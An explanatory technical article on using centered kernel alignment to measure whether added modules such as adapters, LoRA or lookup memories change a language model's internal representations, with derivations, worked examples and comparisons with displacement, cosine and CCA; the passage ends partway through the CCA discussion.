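# Testing with centered kernel alignment whether an added module changes a language model's internal representations

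## What counts as a change in a model's internal representations?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score, normally between 0 and 1, for how similarly two neural networks, or two versions of one network, arrange the same set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it to compare what different networks learn. Researchers now apply it to language models with an added part, such as a small trainable adapter or a large table of stored vectors. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) and *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both used CKA to argue that a lookup memory lets a model form its representations in earlier layers than it otherwise would. How much this argument proves depends on what "change" means and which two things the researchers compared.

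The language model itself is the host here, and the extra part is the added module.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer mainly consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token that could come next.

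The layers do not simply replace one vector with another. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each part of a layer takes its input from a running sum and adds its output back to that sum. They call the sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + o^{(1)} + o^{(2)} + \dots + o^{(\ell)}$$

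Here $o^{(k)}$ is the total that layer $k$ adds, and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an addition at layer 2 may still be there at layer 20. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel earlier additions.

A model's width is how many numbers each hidden state contains, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Its depth is the number of layers. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained have a width of 2,560 and a depth of 30.

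A single hidden state is hard to interpret because its entries have no fixed meaning. Researchers therefore run many inputs through the model and stack the hidden states from one layer into an activation matrix with $N$ rows, one per input, and $D$ columns, one per feature (notation from Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). Comparing two such matrices requires row $i$ to come from the same input in both. For language models, researchers must also choose which token to use for each row, since every text produces one hidden state per token per layer. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of each named entity in a labelled dataset. With 1,000 entities and a width of 2,560, this would give a 1,000 by 2,560 matrix for each layer.

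### How an added module enters the host

A bottleneck adapter is a small network placed inside the host's layers. The adapter in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) shrinks a vector of width $d$ to a much smaller width $m$, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ and adds it to the original vector. Each layer gets two adapters, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Training fits the adapters and new parameters for layer normalisation, the step that rescales vectors inside each layer, while the host's other weights stay frozen. The adapters start with weights close to zero, so at first they pass their input through almost unchanged.

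Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, works on the host's weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a pretrained matrix $W_0$ frozen and learn a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. An input $x$ that used to produce $W_0x$ now produces

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

up to a constant scaling of the second term. The rank $r$, which is the inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$, can be very small: on GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that one or two sufficed where the full dimension was 12,288. Whatever the input, $BAx$ is a combination of the same $r$ columns of $B$, so the direct correction can only push in a few directions (it may still push hard). $B$ starts at zero, which makes the correction exactly zero before training. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the same scheme applied to every linear layer. After training, engineers can fold $BA$ into $W_0$, and then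 there is no separate module left to point at, only a host with slightly different weights.

Cheng and colleagues built Engram, a lookup memory that fetches stored vectors using the last two or three tokens as a key. Hash functions convert the key into positions in large embedding tables, and the module joins the vectors stored there into one. It then compares this vector with the current hidden state to compute a gate between 0 and 1, so that an entry that fits the context badly contributes little. After a short convolution over neighbouring positions, the module adds the result $Y$ to the hidden states $H$, and the layer's attention and feed-forward parts run as usual on the sum. In the 30-layer model, this happens at layers 2 and 15. The memory of Zheng and colleagues also adds $Y$ to $H$, and differs mainly in its keys, which come from the hidden states instead of the tokens.

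*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) writes adapters and LoRA in the same form, as a vector $\Delta h$ added to a hidden vector in the host. It does the same for prefix tuning, which gives attention extra trainable vectors to draw on, except that the addition also scales down the host's own contribution, so $h$ becomes $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda\Delta h$. The modified vector need not be the residual stream. LoRA often changes the queries and values inside attention, so its effect enters the residual stream only after attention has mixed it across positions.

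### Displacement, rearrangement and behaviour

When a module adds $Y$ to the activation matrix $H$, the new matrix is $H' = H + Y$. If any entry of $Y is not zero, the representations have changed, and no CKA or other experiment is needed to show it. Even an untrained adapter of the kind Houlsby and colleagues use would meet this standard, because its weights start at small random values. He and colleagues also note that a modification at one point indirectly influences the hidden states that come after it.

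So whether the representations changed is a trivial question. The useful questions are how much they changed, in what respect, in which layers and with what consequence. "In what respect" needs the most care, because "change" has at least three senses.

Displacement is how far an individual hidden state moves. For input $i$, it is the length of $h'_i - h_i$, which can be divided by the length of $h_i$ to give a relative size.

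Rearrangement is a change in the relations among examples, such as which inputs lie close together, which lie far apart, and at what angles. A module can move hidden states a long way without rearranging them. Suppose three inputs have the hidden states (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), so the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. A module that adds (10, 10) to all three moves each by about 14 but leaves those distances unchanged. A different module moves only the third, from (0, 4) to (0, 0.5). The average displacement is now 1.2, but the third input, previously the outlier, is now close to the first. The first module therefore causes far more displacement than the second but no rearrangement. Rotating all the hidden states about the origin can also move them a long way while preserving every distance and angle.

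Altered behaviour is a change in what the model outputs. Klabunde and colleagues call similarity between outputs functional similarity, treat it as separate from similarity between representations, and warn that neither kind of similarity guarantees the other. However, if two models disagree in their outputs and the final output step cannot account for the disagreement, their representations must differ at some layer. That difference need not be a rearrangement. Adding one fixed vector to every final hidden state preserves all the distances between the states, but it can still raise one token's score enough to make the model predict that token in every context.

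Two kinds of intervention can test whether an internal change affects behaviour. Ablation disables a component and measures how much worse the model performs. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another to test whether they produce the same effect there.

An ablation by Houlsby and colleagues suggests that an added module can change a model's hidden states with little effect on task performance. They took BERT models with adapters trained for text classification and removed adapters without retraining. Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered performance by at most 2%. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing them from layers 0 to 4 together made almost no difference, although these adapters presumably added something to the hidden states, since they started from random weights and were then trained. Removing all the adapters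 lowered the score to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, a test of grammaticality. A model would get the same scores by always guessing the most common answer.

### Three comparisons

A measured change is always a difference between two models or two runs, and studies of added modules choose the pair in three ways.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| On/off | All weights and the test text | Whether the module's output reaches the host |
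| Before/after | The test text, the host's design and its starting weights | The module, plus any host weights that training moved |
| Separately trained | The test text and, in careful studies, the training data and model size | The module, whatever the designers removed to make room for it, and all the learned weights |

Only the on/off comparison isolates the module's immediate effect. The researcher runs the same weights on the same text twice, setting the module's output to zero the second time, so only the module can cause a difference in hidden states. Hidden states before the insertion point must match exactly, apart from rounding, so comparing them is a way to check the code. The text must be fixed in advance, because if each run generates its own continuation, the two runs soon process different tokens and the rows of their activation matrices no longer correspond.

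At later layers, the immediate difference includes both $Y$ and its effects on the host's computation. With memories at layers 2 and 15, the gate at layer 15 depends on hidden states that the memory at layer 2 has already altered, so switching off both measures their joint effect.

The "off" run also doesn't always show what the host would have been without the module. Cheng and colleagues turned off the Engram memory module in a model that had trained with it from the start. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge and 81–93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the procedure creates a "training-inference inconsistency", because the host had never run without its memory during training. Some of the loss may come from that mismatch rather than from missing facts. The comparison correctly measures what the memory contributes to this host, but not how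 well a host trained without a memory would have performed.

If the host model stays frozen, comparing it with the module on and off is the same as comparing it before and after training. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting $BA$ from a merged LoRA matrix recovers $W_0$, so if nothing else was trained, turning LoRA off restores the original model. With the adapters of Houlsby and colleagues, training also changes the host's layer-normalisation parameters, so removing the adapters but keeping those parameters leaves a host that differs from the one before training.

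Before/after comparisons become hard to read once the host's weights move as well. Zheng and colleagues offer a useful set of cases. They attached a memory of about 200 million parameters to Qwen3-1.7B, a small pretrained model, and trained on driving data. With the host frozen, accuracy on one driving exam rose from 50.59% to 55.73%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the host without a memory reached 56.91%. Training the memory first and then the whole model reached 62.45%. In that last case, a comparison of hidden states before and after would mix the memory's output with the effects of rewriting the host. An extra run of the final model with the memory off separates them:

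$$H_{\text{after, on}} - H_{\text{before}} = (H_{\text{after, on}} - H_{\text{after, off}}) + (H_{\text{after, off}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

The first bracket is the memory's immediate effect, and the second is the effect of the change in the host's weights, measured with the memory turned off. For displacements, the two add up exactly to the total change. Similarity scores such as CKA do not add up this way, so a researcher who uses them has to report the score for each pair of representations separately.

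Freezing the host does not preserve its behaviour, either. In the frozen-host case, the average over five general benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 67.0%. The host's weights had not changed, so the added memory must have caused the drop.

Comparing separately trained models instead tests what sort of model training produces when the module is there from the beginning. Cheng and colleagues trained their two main models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks and activates a few of them per token. To fit the memory's 5.7 billion parameters within the same total, the version with memory has 55 of these selectable experts per layer instead of 72. A difference between the two models could therefore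 come from the added memory, the missing experts, or the way each model's training happened to unfold. Zheng and colleagues also trained their models from scratch and similarly cut the selectable experts from 16 to 12.

Separately trained models also lack the shared coordinates that displacement relies on. Elhage and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Nothing therefore makes two training runs store the same information along the same axes. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) similarly notes that neurons have no natural correspondence across networks. In an extreme case, every hidden state in a second model could be the exact negative of its counterpart in the first, and the two models would still produce the same outputs. Subtracting one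 activation matrix from the other would then give a large displacement even though the models compute the same thing.

A rotation preserves the relations among examples. If $Q$ is a rotation, the inner products between the rows of $HQ$ equal those between the rows of $H$, because $HQ(HQ)^\top = HH^\top$. CKA is computed from these inner products, so it can compare models that share no coordinates. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts that CKA was first recommended because it could identify the corresponding layers of architecturally identical networks trained from different starting weights, which several older indices failed to do. Ignoring rotations is harder to justify when comparing the same model with the module on and off, because both runs share their coordinates, and if the module rotates the hidden states, the host model's later weights do not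 rotate with them.

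## How is CKA calculated, and what does the number mean?

CKA takes two activation matrices that describe the same inputs and returns a single number. Call the matrices $X$, with $N$ rows and $D_X$ columns, and $Y$, with $N$ rows and $D_Y$ columns. (Here $Y$ is a full set of hidden states, not a module's output.)

### From hidden states to a score

Corresponding rows of the two matrices come from the same input and token. The researcher centres each column by subtracting its mean over the $N$ examples. This removes any constant vector added to all the hidden states in a matrix.

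Without centring, the score can be badly misleading. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, defined the centred score as a way to choose kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two examples are. In their example, a share $\alpha$ of the points sits at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest sit at (1, 0) with the label +1. Position predicts the label perfectly, so the score should be 1. With a kernel that adds 1 to the inner product, the older uncentred score is $\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$, or 0.71 for two equal groups. The centred score is 1 however the points are divided between the two groups. On one real dataset, the kernels' centred scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their accuracy, while the uncentred scores had a correlation of −0.45.

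The next step is to form the two Gram matrices from the centred data:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

Entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the hidden states for examples $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when both states differ from the average in the same direction, and negative when they differ in opposite directions. $K$ therefore describes how the first representation arranges the examples, and $L$ does the same for the second.

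To compare the two tables, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

This is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) proposed to detect dependence between two sets of variables. It is large when pairs of examples that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other. Many papers write it as $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)/(N-1)^2$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In that version, the Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ come from uncentred data. Multiplying a Gram matrix by $H$ on both sides has the same effect as centring the features first (Alvarez, 2026, *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*).

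HSIC depends on the size of the hidden states: doubling every number in $X$ multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by normalising: it divides the HSIC of $K$ and $L$ by the geometric mean of two others, the HSIC of $K$ with itself and that of $L$ with itself. The factors of $(N-1)^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

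If each Gram matrix is read as one long list of $N^2$ numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 only when one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Cosines can in general be negative, but Cortes and colleagues proved that this one cannot. For linear CKA, a score of 0 means that no feature in $X$ is correlated with any feature in $Y$. (With few examples, even unrelated data score well above 0, a bias that debiased CKA corrects.)

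Because the score is a cosine, it isn't a percentage. A CKA of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the representation survived.

The three inputs from the earlier example have hidden states (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The module that adds (10, 10) to all of them gives a CKA of exactly 1, because centring removes a shift shared by every input. The module that moves only the third input, to (0, 0.5), gives 0.66, because it changes the inputs' positions relative to one another.

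Linear CKA can be calculated from the distances between examples alone, without the hidden states. This is because, as Alvarez shows, the centred Gram matrix of inner products is identical to the matrix obtained by centring $-\frac{1}{2}$ times the squared distances. Neuroscientists use a similar method, representational similarity analysis, which compares two tables of dissimilarities between stimuli. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that this method is largely equivalent to CKA once it includes a centring step.

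### Comparing examples or comparing features

With plain inner products, there is a second route to the same score. The sum of the entry-by-entry products of $K$ and $L$ is the trace of $KL$, and a trace does not change when the last factor moves to the front:

$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Doing the same in the denominator gives the usual formula for linear CKA, with $X$ and $Y$ centred:

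$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The left side of the first equation compares examples, and the right side compares features. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is, up to a factor of $N-1$, the covariance between one feature of $Y$ and one feature of $X$. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* notes that statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient.

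Both routes work when the models have different widths, such as 2,560 and 4,096, because $K$ and $L$ are always $N$ by $N$, and $Y^\top X$ can be rectangular, with $D_Y$ rows and $D_X$ columns. However, corresponding rows of $X$ and $Y$ must come from the same input. Suppose a model has a single feature with the values (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 on four inputs. Its CKA with itself is 1. If someone accidentally swaps the second and third rows in one copy, that copy becomes (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. Its inner product with the original is then 0, so the CKA is also 0, even though both copies contain the same four hidden states.

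The example-side calculation takes less memory and computation when there are fewer examples than features, and the feature-side calculation takes less when there are more. For 1,000 hidden states of width 2,560, a Gram matrix has 1 million entries and $X^\top X$ has about 6.6 million. For 100,000 hidden states, the Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while $X^\top X$ still has 6.6 million. The number of multiplications grows as $N^2D$ on the example side and as $ND^2$ on the feature side. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2008) also reports that the computation for a test based on HSIC grows quadratically with the sample size. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), which considers CKA as a training objective for matching image and text models, notes that factorising the kernel makes the computation grow linearly with the number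 of examples. The feature-side formula does this for linear CKA.

### Replacing the inner product

CKA also works with other kernels. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, which turns the distance between two hidden states into a similarity:

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The researcher fills $K$ and $L$ with these values, centres them with $H$ and proceeds as before. This kernel corresponds to an infinite number of features, so the exact calculation cannot work from the features directly and needs the $N$ by $N$ matrices.

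The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines which distances affect the score. Two examples one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at three bandwidths it is 0.01. Beyond that it is practically 0, whether the examples are five bandwidths apart or fifty. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, describes the resulting dissimilarity as a saturating function of distance. With a small bandwidth, the score therefore depends mainly on which examples are close neighbours.

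*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* sets the bandwidth $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, separately for each representation. If all the hidden states double in size, the median and the bandwidth also double, so the score stays the same. With a fixed bandwidth, the score could change.

At the other extreme, RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows. Alvarez measures $\sigma$ in units of the median distance and defines the eccentricity $\rho$ as the largest distance divided by the median. The gap between the two versions shrinks in proportion to $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, so they give nearly the same value when $\sigma$ is well above $\rho$. In the experiments of *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, they also mostly agreed at smaller bandwidths, so the paper uses the linear version by default.

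### Changes that leave the score at 1

Rotating or reflecting the representations does not change linear CKA, because all inner products stay the same. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every number in $X$ by one constant, does not change it either, because the constant cancels in the normalisation.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that a measure for comparing networks should not change when a layer's activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, gives the same network, and any reordering can be made from rotations and reflections. Also, if a network's initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, rotating its activations by a fixed amount does not change the distribution of paths that training can take, whereas an arbitrary linear transformation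 would. The paper discusses uniform scaling more briefly, as something one would expect not to affect a measure.

A layer that computes $XW$ from its input $X$ gets the same result from the input $XA$ and weights $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$. Since the next layer can undo any such transformation, one might want a similarity measure that ignores all of them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has this property. It looks for linear combinations of features in one representation that correlate with linear combinations in the other.

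The paper's main objection is a theorem about measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. Let $s$ be such a measure, and let $X$ and $Y$ have the same width $D$, with $D \geq N$. If the $N$ hidden states in each are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, then $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for any third representation $Z$.

To prove this, we extend $X$ to a square invertible matrix $X'$ by adding rows that span the directions its own rows leave out, and extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and $XA = Y$. Since multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the measure, $X$ and $Y$ get the same score. With 1,000 named entities and a width of 2,560, such a measure would typically give every layer of a model the same score, whatever the layers compute.

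The second objection holds even when examples are plentiful. An invertible map can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, so a measure that ignores all such maps must treat high-variance and low-variance directions as equally important. The paper considers the variances informative because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and because gradient descent, at least in linear models, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. This also explains why CKA ignores rescaling only when it is the same for every feature. A measure that ignored both rotations and separate rescalings of each feature would ignore every invertible map, because combining the two can produce any such map.

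### Why high-variance directions dominate

CKA's preference for high-variance directions becomes explicit if the Gram matrices are broken into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary, ordered from most variance to least. Any centred Gram matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

$$XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top, \qquad YY^\top = \sum_j \mu_j v_j v_j^\top$$

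Each $u_i$ is a list of $N$ numbers, scaled to length 1, that gives the position of every example along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is $N-1$ times the variance in that direction. The $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ play the same roles for $Y$. Multiplying $u_iu_i^\top$ and $v_jv_j^\top$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives $(u_i \cdot v_j)^2$. Different $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other, as are different $v_j$, so the denominator simplifies too:

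$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The factor $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is the squared correlation between the examples' positions along one direction of $X$ and one direction of $Y$. CKA adds up these squared correlations, weighting each by the product of the two eigenvalues. If one direction has ten times the spread of another in both representations, it has a hundred times the variance, and its match with its counterpart counts ten thousand times as much.

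*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that two separately trained image classifiers shared mainly the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, they shared only about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

Language models can be even more lopsided. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that a single direction holds at least 90% of the variance in the final layer of the medium-sized GPT-2. It also reports that the layer's participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, is 1.17. This ratio equals 1 if one direction has all the variance and equals the width if every direction has the same share. These figures imply that the top direction contributes about 95% or more of $\sum\lambda_i^2$, the quantity that sets the weights in CKA, so a CKA score for such a layer mostly describes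 one direction. But GPT-2's predictions also depend on the other directions. Keeping only the 32 with the most variance raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 29.3 to 269.

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found the same concentration when they compared neighbouring layers in Llama 2 chat models. They calculated each layer's average CKA with its neighbours and used CCA to measure how well the top three principal components matched. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the two measures across layers was 0.88 to 0.94 on five datasets. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets and 0.41 on the fifth, where they needed four components to follow the CKA pattern. The match among the top ten components did not follow CKA in the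 case they plotted. These correlations across the layers of particular models don't prove that three directions always determine the score, but they are what we would expect from the eigenvalue form for data with a few dominant directions.

### One edit, four inputs

A case small enough to calculate by hand shows what this weighting does to a test of an added module. Take four inputs and three patterns across them:

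$$a = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad b = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad c = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Each pattern averages zero, has length 1 and is uncorrelated with the other two. The host represents the inputs with two features, $X = [s\,a,\; b]$, where the number $s$ sets how large the first feature is. The module leaves the first feature alone and turns the second from $b$ into $b + c$, which is (1, −1, 0, 0). The hidden states before and after are:

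| Input | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s/2, 1/2) | (s/2, 1) |
| 2 | (s/2, −1/2) | (s/2, −1) |
| 3 | (−s/2, 1/2) | (−s/2, 0) |
| 4 | (−s/2, −1/2) | (−s/2, 0) |

This drastic edit doubles the distance between inputs 1 and 2 and puts inputs 3 and 4 at the same point, so nothing calculated from these hidden states alone can distinguish input 3 from input 4.

The columns are already centred. Since $a$, $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated, the three products in the formula for linear CKA are diagonal:

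$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}s^2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}s^2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}s^2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator is $s^4+1$, and the denominator is $\sqrt{s^4+1}\,\sqrt{s^4+4}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{s^4+1}{s^4+4}}$$

| Size of the untouched feature, s | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.982 |
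| 10 | 0.99985 |

In every row of this table, the module moves each hidden state by 0.5 and merges inputs 3 and 4. The rows differ only in the feature that the module does not edit. At $s = 10$, that feature contributes 10,000 to the numerator and the edited feature contributes 1, so most readers would take the score to mean that the module had changed nothing.

A fixed cutoff cannot solve this problem. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the hidden states of 17 language models with and without a system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message). They counted a layer as modified when its average CKA fell below 0.95. By that rule, the edit counts as a modification at $s = 2$ but not at $s = 3$.

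They also prove a general result that explains part of the pattern. If a change $E$ turns the centred matrix $X$ into $X + E$, then, apart from terms that are negligible for small changes,

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \;\leq\; \frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F}$$

The drop in CKA grows with the square of the size of the change, because a cosine is almost flat near an angle of zero. In the four-input case with $s = 1$, CKA falls by 0.005 if the module adds only $0.1c$ and by 0.020 if it adds $0.2c$, so doubling the edit quadruples the drop. The size of $s$ matters because a large feature anywhere in $X$ increases $\|X^\top X\|_F$ in the denominator, which limits how far a given edit can lower the score. At $s = 10$, the limit is about 0.02 and the actual drop is 0.00015.

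Usama and Chang regard this insensitivity as an advantage because it makes CKA robust to small perturbations. They also found that larger changes in the hidden states were associated with more layers below the cutoff, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95. But the insensitivity also means that a module can have a real effect even when CKA is 0.99.

The RBF kernel helps only a little here. At $s = 10$, RBF CKA for the same edit is about 0.999 with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance, and about 0.987 with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median. The smaller bandwidth gives more weight to whether inputs 3 and 4 are close together, but the large gap between the two pairs still affects the score most.

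The weighting can also produce the opposite error. If the host has the features $[a, b]$ and the module appends a third feature, $3c$, without altering the first two, CKA falls to $\sqrt{2/83}$, or 0.155, even though everything the host represented before is still there. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a general version of this for recurrent networks. Adding strong irrelevant noise across many neurons to a representation reduces its CKA with the noise-free original to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original occupies and $P$ is the number of examples. CKA can therefore be low because the module added one high-variance feature, or high because the host already had high variance in some other direction.

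### The layer-matching test

CKA owes much of its reputation to one experiment in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, layer 3 of one should resemble the other's layer 3 more than its layer 5. The experiment used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Leaving out the output layers, the paper found the most similar layer in each of the other nine networks for every layer of every network, and counted how often the two were in the same position.

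The paper also reports results of the same test on ten Transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers and trained to translate English into German. The second column of numbers below is for hidden states taken just after a sublayer adds its output to the residual stream.

| Measure | Image networks, % correct | Translation Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of median | 99.1 | 98.1 |
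| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 of median | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 95.2 |

On the image networks, linear CKA was almost perfect and the older measures mostly failed. Linear CKA did much better than linear HSIC, even though the two differ only in normalisation. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations can score highly against almost any other layer.

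The Transformer results are less well known but matter more for language models. CCA matched the sublayers better than linear CKA did at the point where a memory such as Engram adds its output. The ranking reversed when the paper took the hidden states after the step that rescales each feature, where linear CKA was right 95.6% of the time and CCA 87.8%. The 99.3% figure is therefore good evidence about small image classifiers, but it does not establish that linear CKA is the best choice for a residual stream.

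The test also measures a different ability from the one an on/off comparison needs. To match layers, a measure only has to rank the right layer above the wrong ones, and layers at different depths can differ a great deal. That ability helps a researcher who is comparing separately trained models find which baseline layer a given layer most resembles. In an on/off comparison, the researcher already knows which layers correspond. The difficulty is telling whether, at a score of 0.99985, the module has merged a pair of inputs or made no meaningful change.

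## Which other measures are available, and what does each one compare?

Running the same model with the module on and off gives hidden states in the same coordinates, so a researcher can subtract each hidden state from its counterpart. Subtraction can detect changes that barely affect CKA, because CKA uses only the relations among examples. However, subtraction fails when the two models were trained separately.

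### Comparing each hidden state with itself

Let $X$ hold the hidden states with the module off and $Y$ the hidden states with it on. Relative displacement is the size of the difference divided by the size of the original:

$$\frac{\|Y-X\|_F}{\|X\|_F}$$

In the four-input case, where the module merges inputs 3 and 4, the displacement equals $1/\sqrt{s^2+1}$, which is 0.707 at $s=1$, 0.447 at $s=2$ and 0.0995 at $s=10$. At $s=10$, a CKA of 0.99985 is easier to dismiss as rounding error than a displacement of about 10%, because displacement grows in proportion to the size of the edit, while the drop in CKA grows with the square of that size.

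Displacement doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. In the four-input case, the module raises the second feature by 0.5 for two inputs and lowers it by 0.5 for the other two. If it raised all four by 0.5, $\|Y-X\|_F$ would still be 1 and the displacement at $s=10$ would still be 0.0995, but no inputs would merge and CKA would be exactly 1. Displacement also makes every edit look small when all the hidden states share a large average vector, because that vector makes $\|X\|_F$ large. Subtracting the average from $X$ in the denominator helps.

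Per-token cosine compares directions instead of positions:

$$\cos_i = \frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the length of each hidden state. If a module doubles every state, the cosine stays at 1, although the relative displacement is 100%. Like CKA, cosine stays close to 1 when changes are small. In the four-input case at $s=10$, its average is 0.995, although each hidden state has turned by almost 6 degrees. Averages can also hide the effect of a module that acts on few tokens, as a gated memory might. If the module turned 1% of the hidden states by 90 degrees and left the rest unchanged, the mean cosine would be 0.99, so the distribution over tokens is worth reporting.

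These two measures change when only one run is rotated but not when both are rotated together, as an on/off comparison requires. In a before/after comparison where training changed the host's weights, the two versions started with the same coordinates but may no longer share them.

### Fitting one representation to the other

Separately trained models need some form of alignment first. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations of features in $X$ and $Y$ that correlate most strongly:

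$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yv_i)$$

Each new pair of combinations must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is usually the mean of the $\rho_i$. In the four-input case, where the module turns $b$ into $b+c$, the correlations are 1 and 0.707, so the mean is 0.854. This score doesn't depend on $s$ because CCA ignores every invertible linear map, including one that shrinks the first feature. For the same reason, the score would be the same if $b$ were negligible noise.

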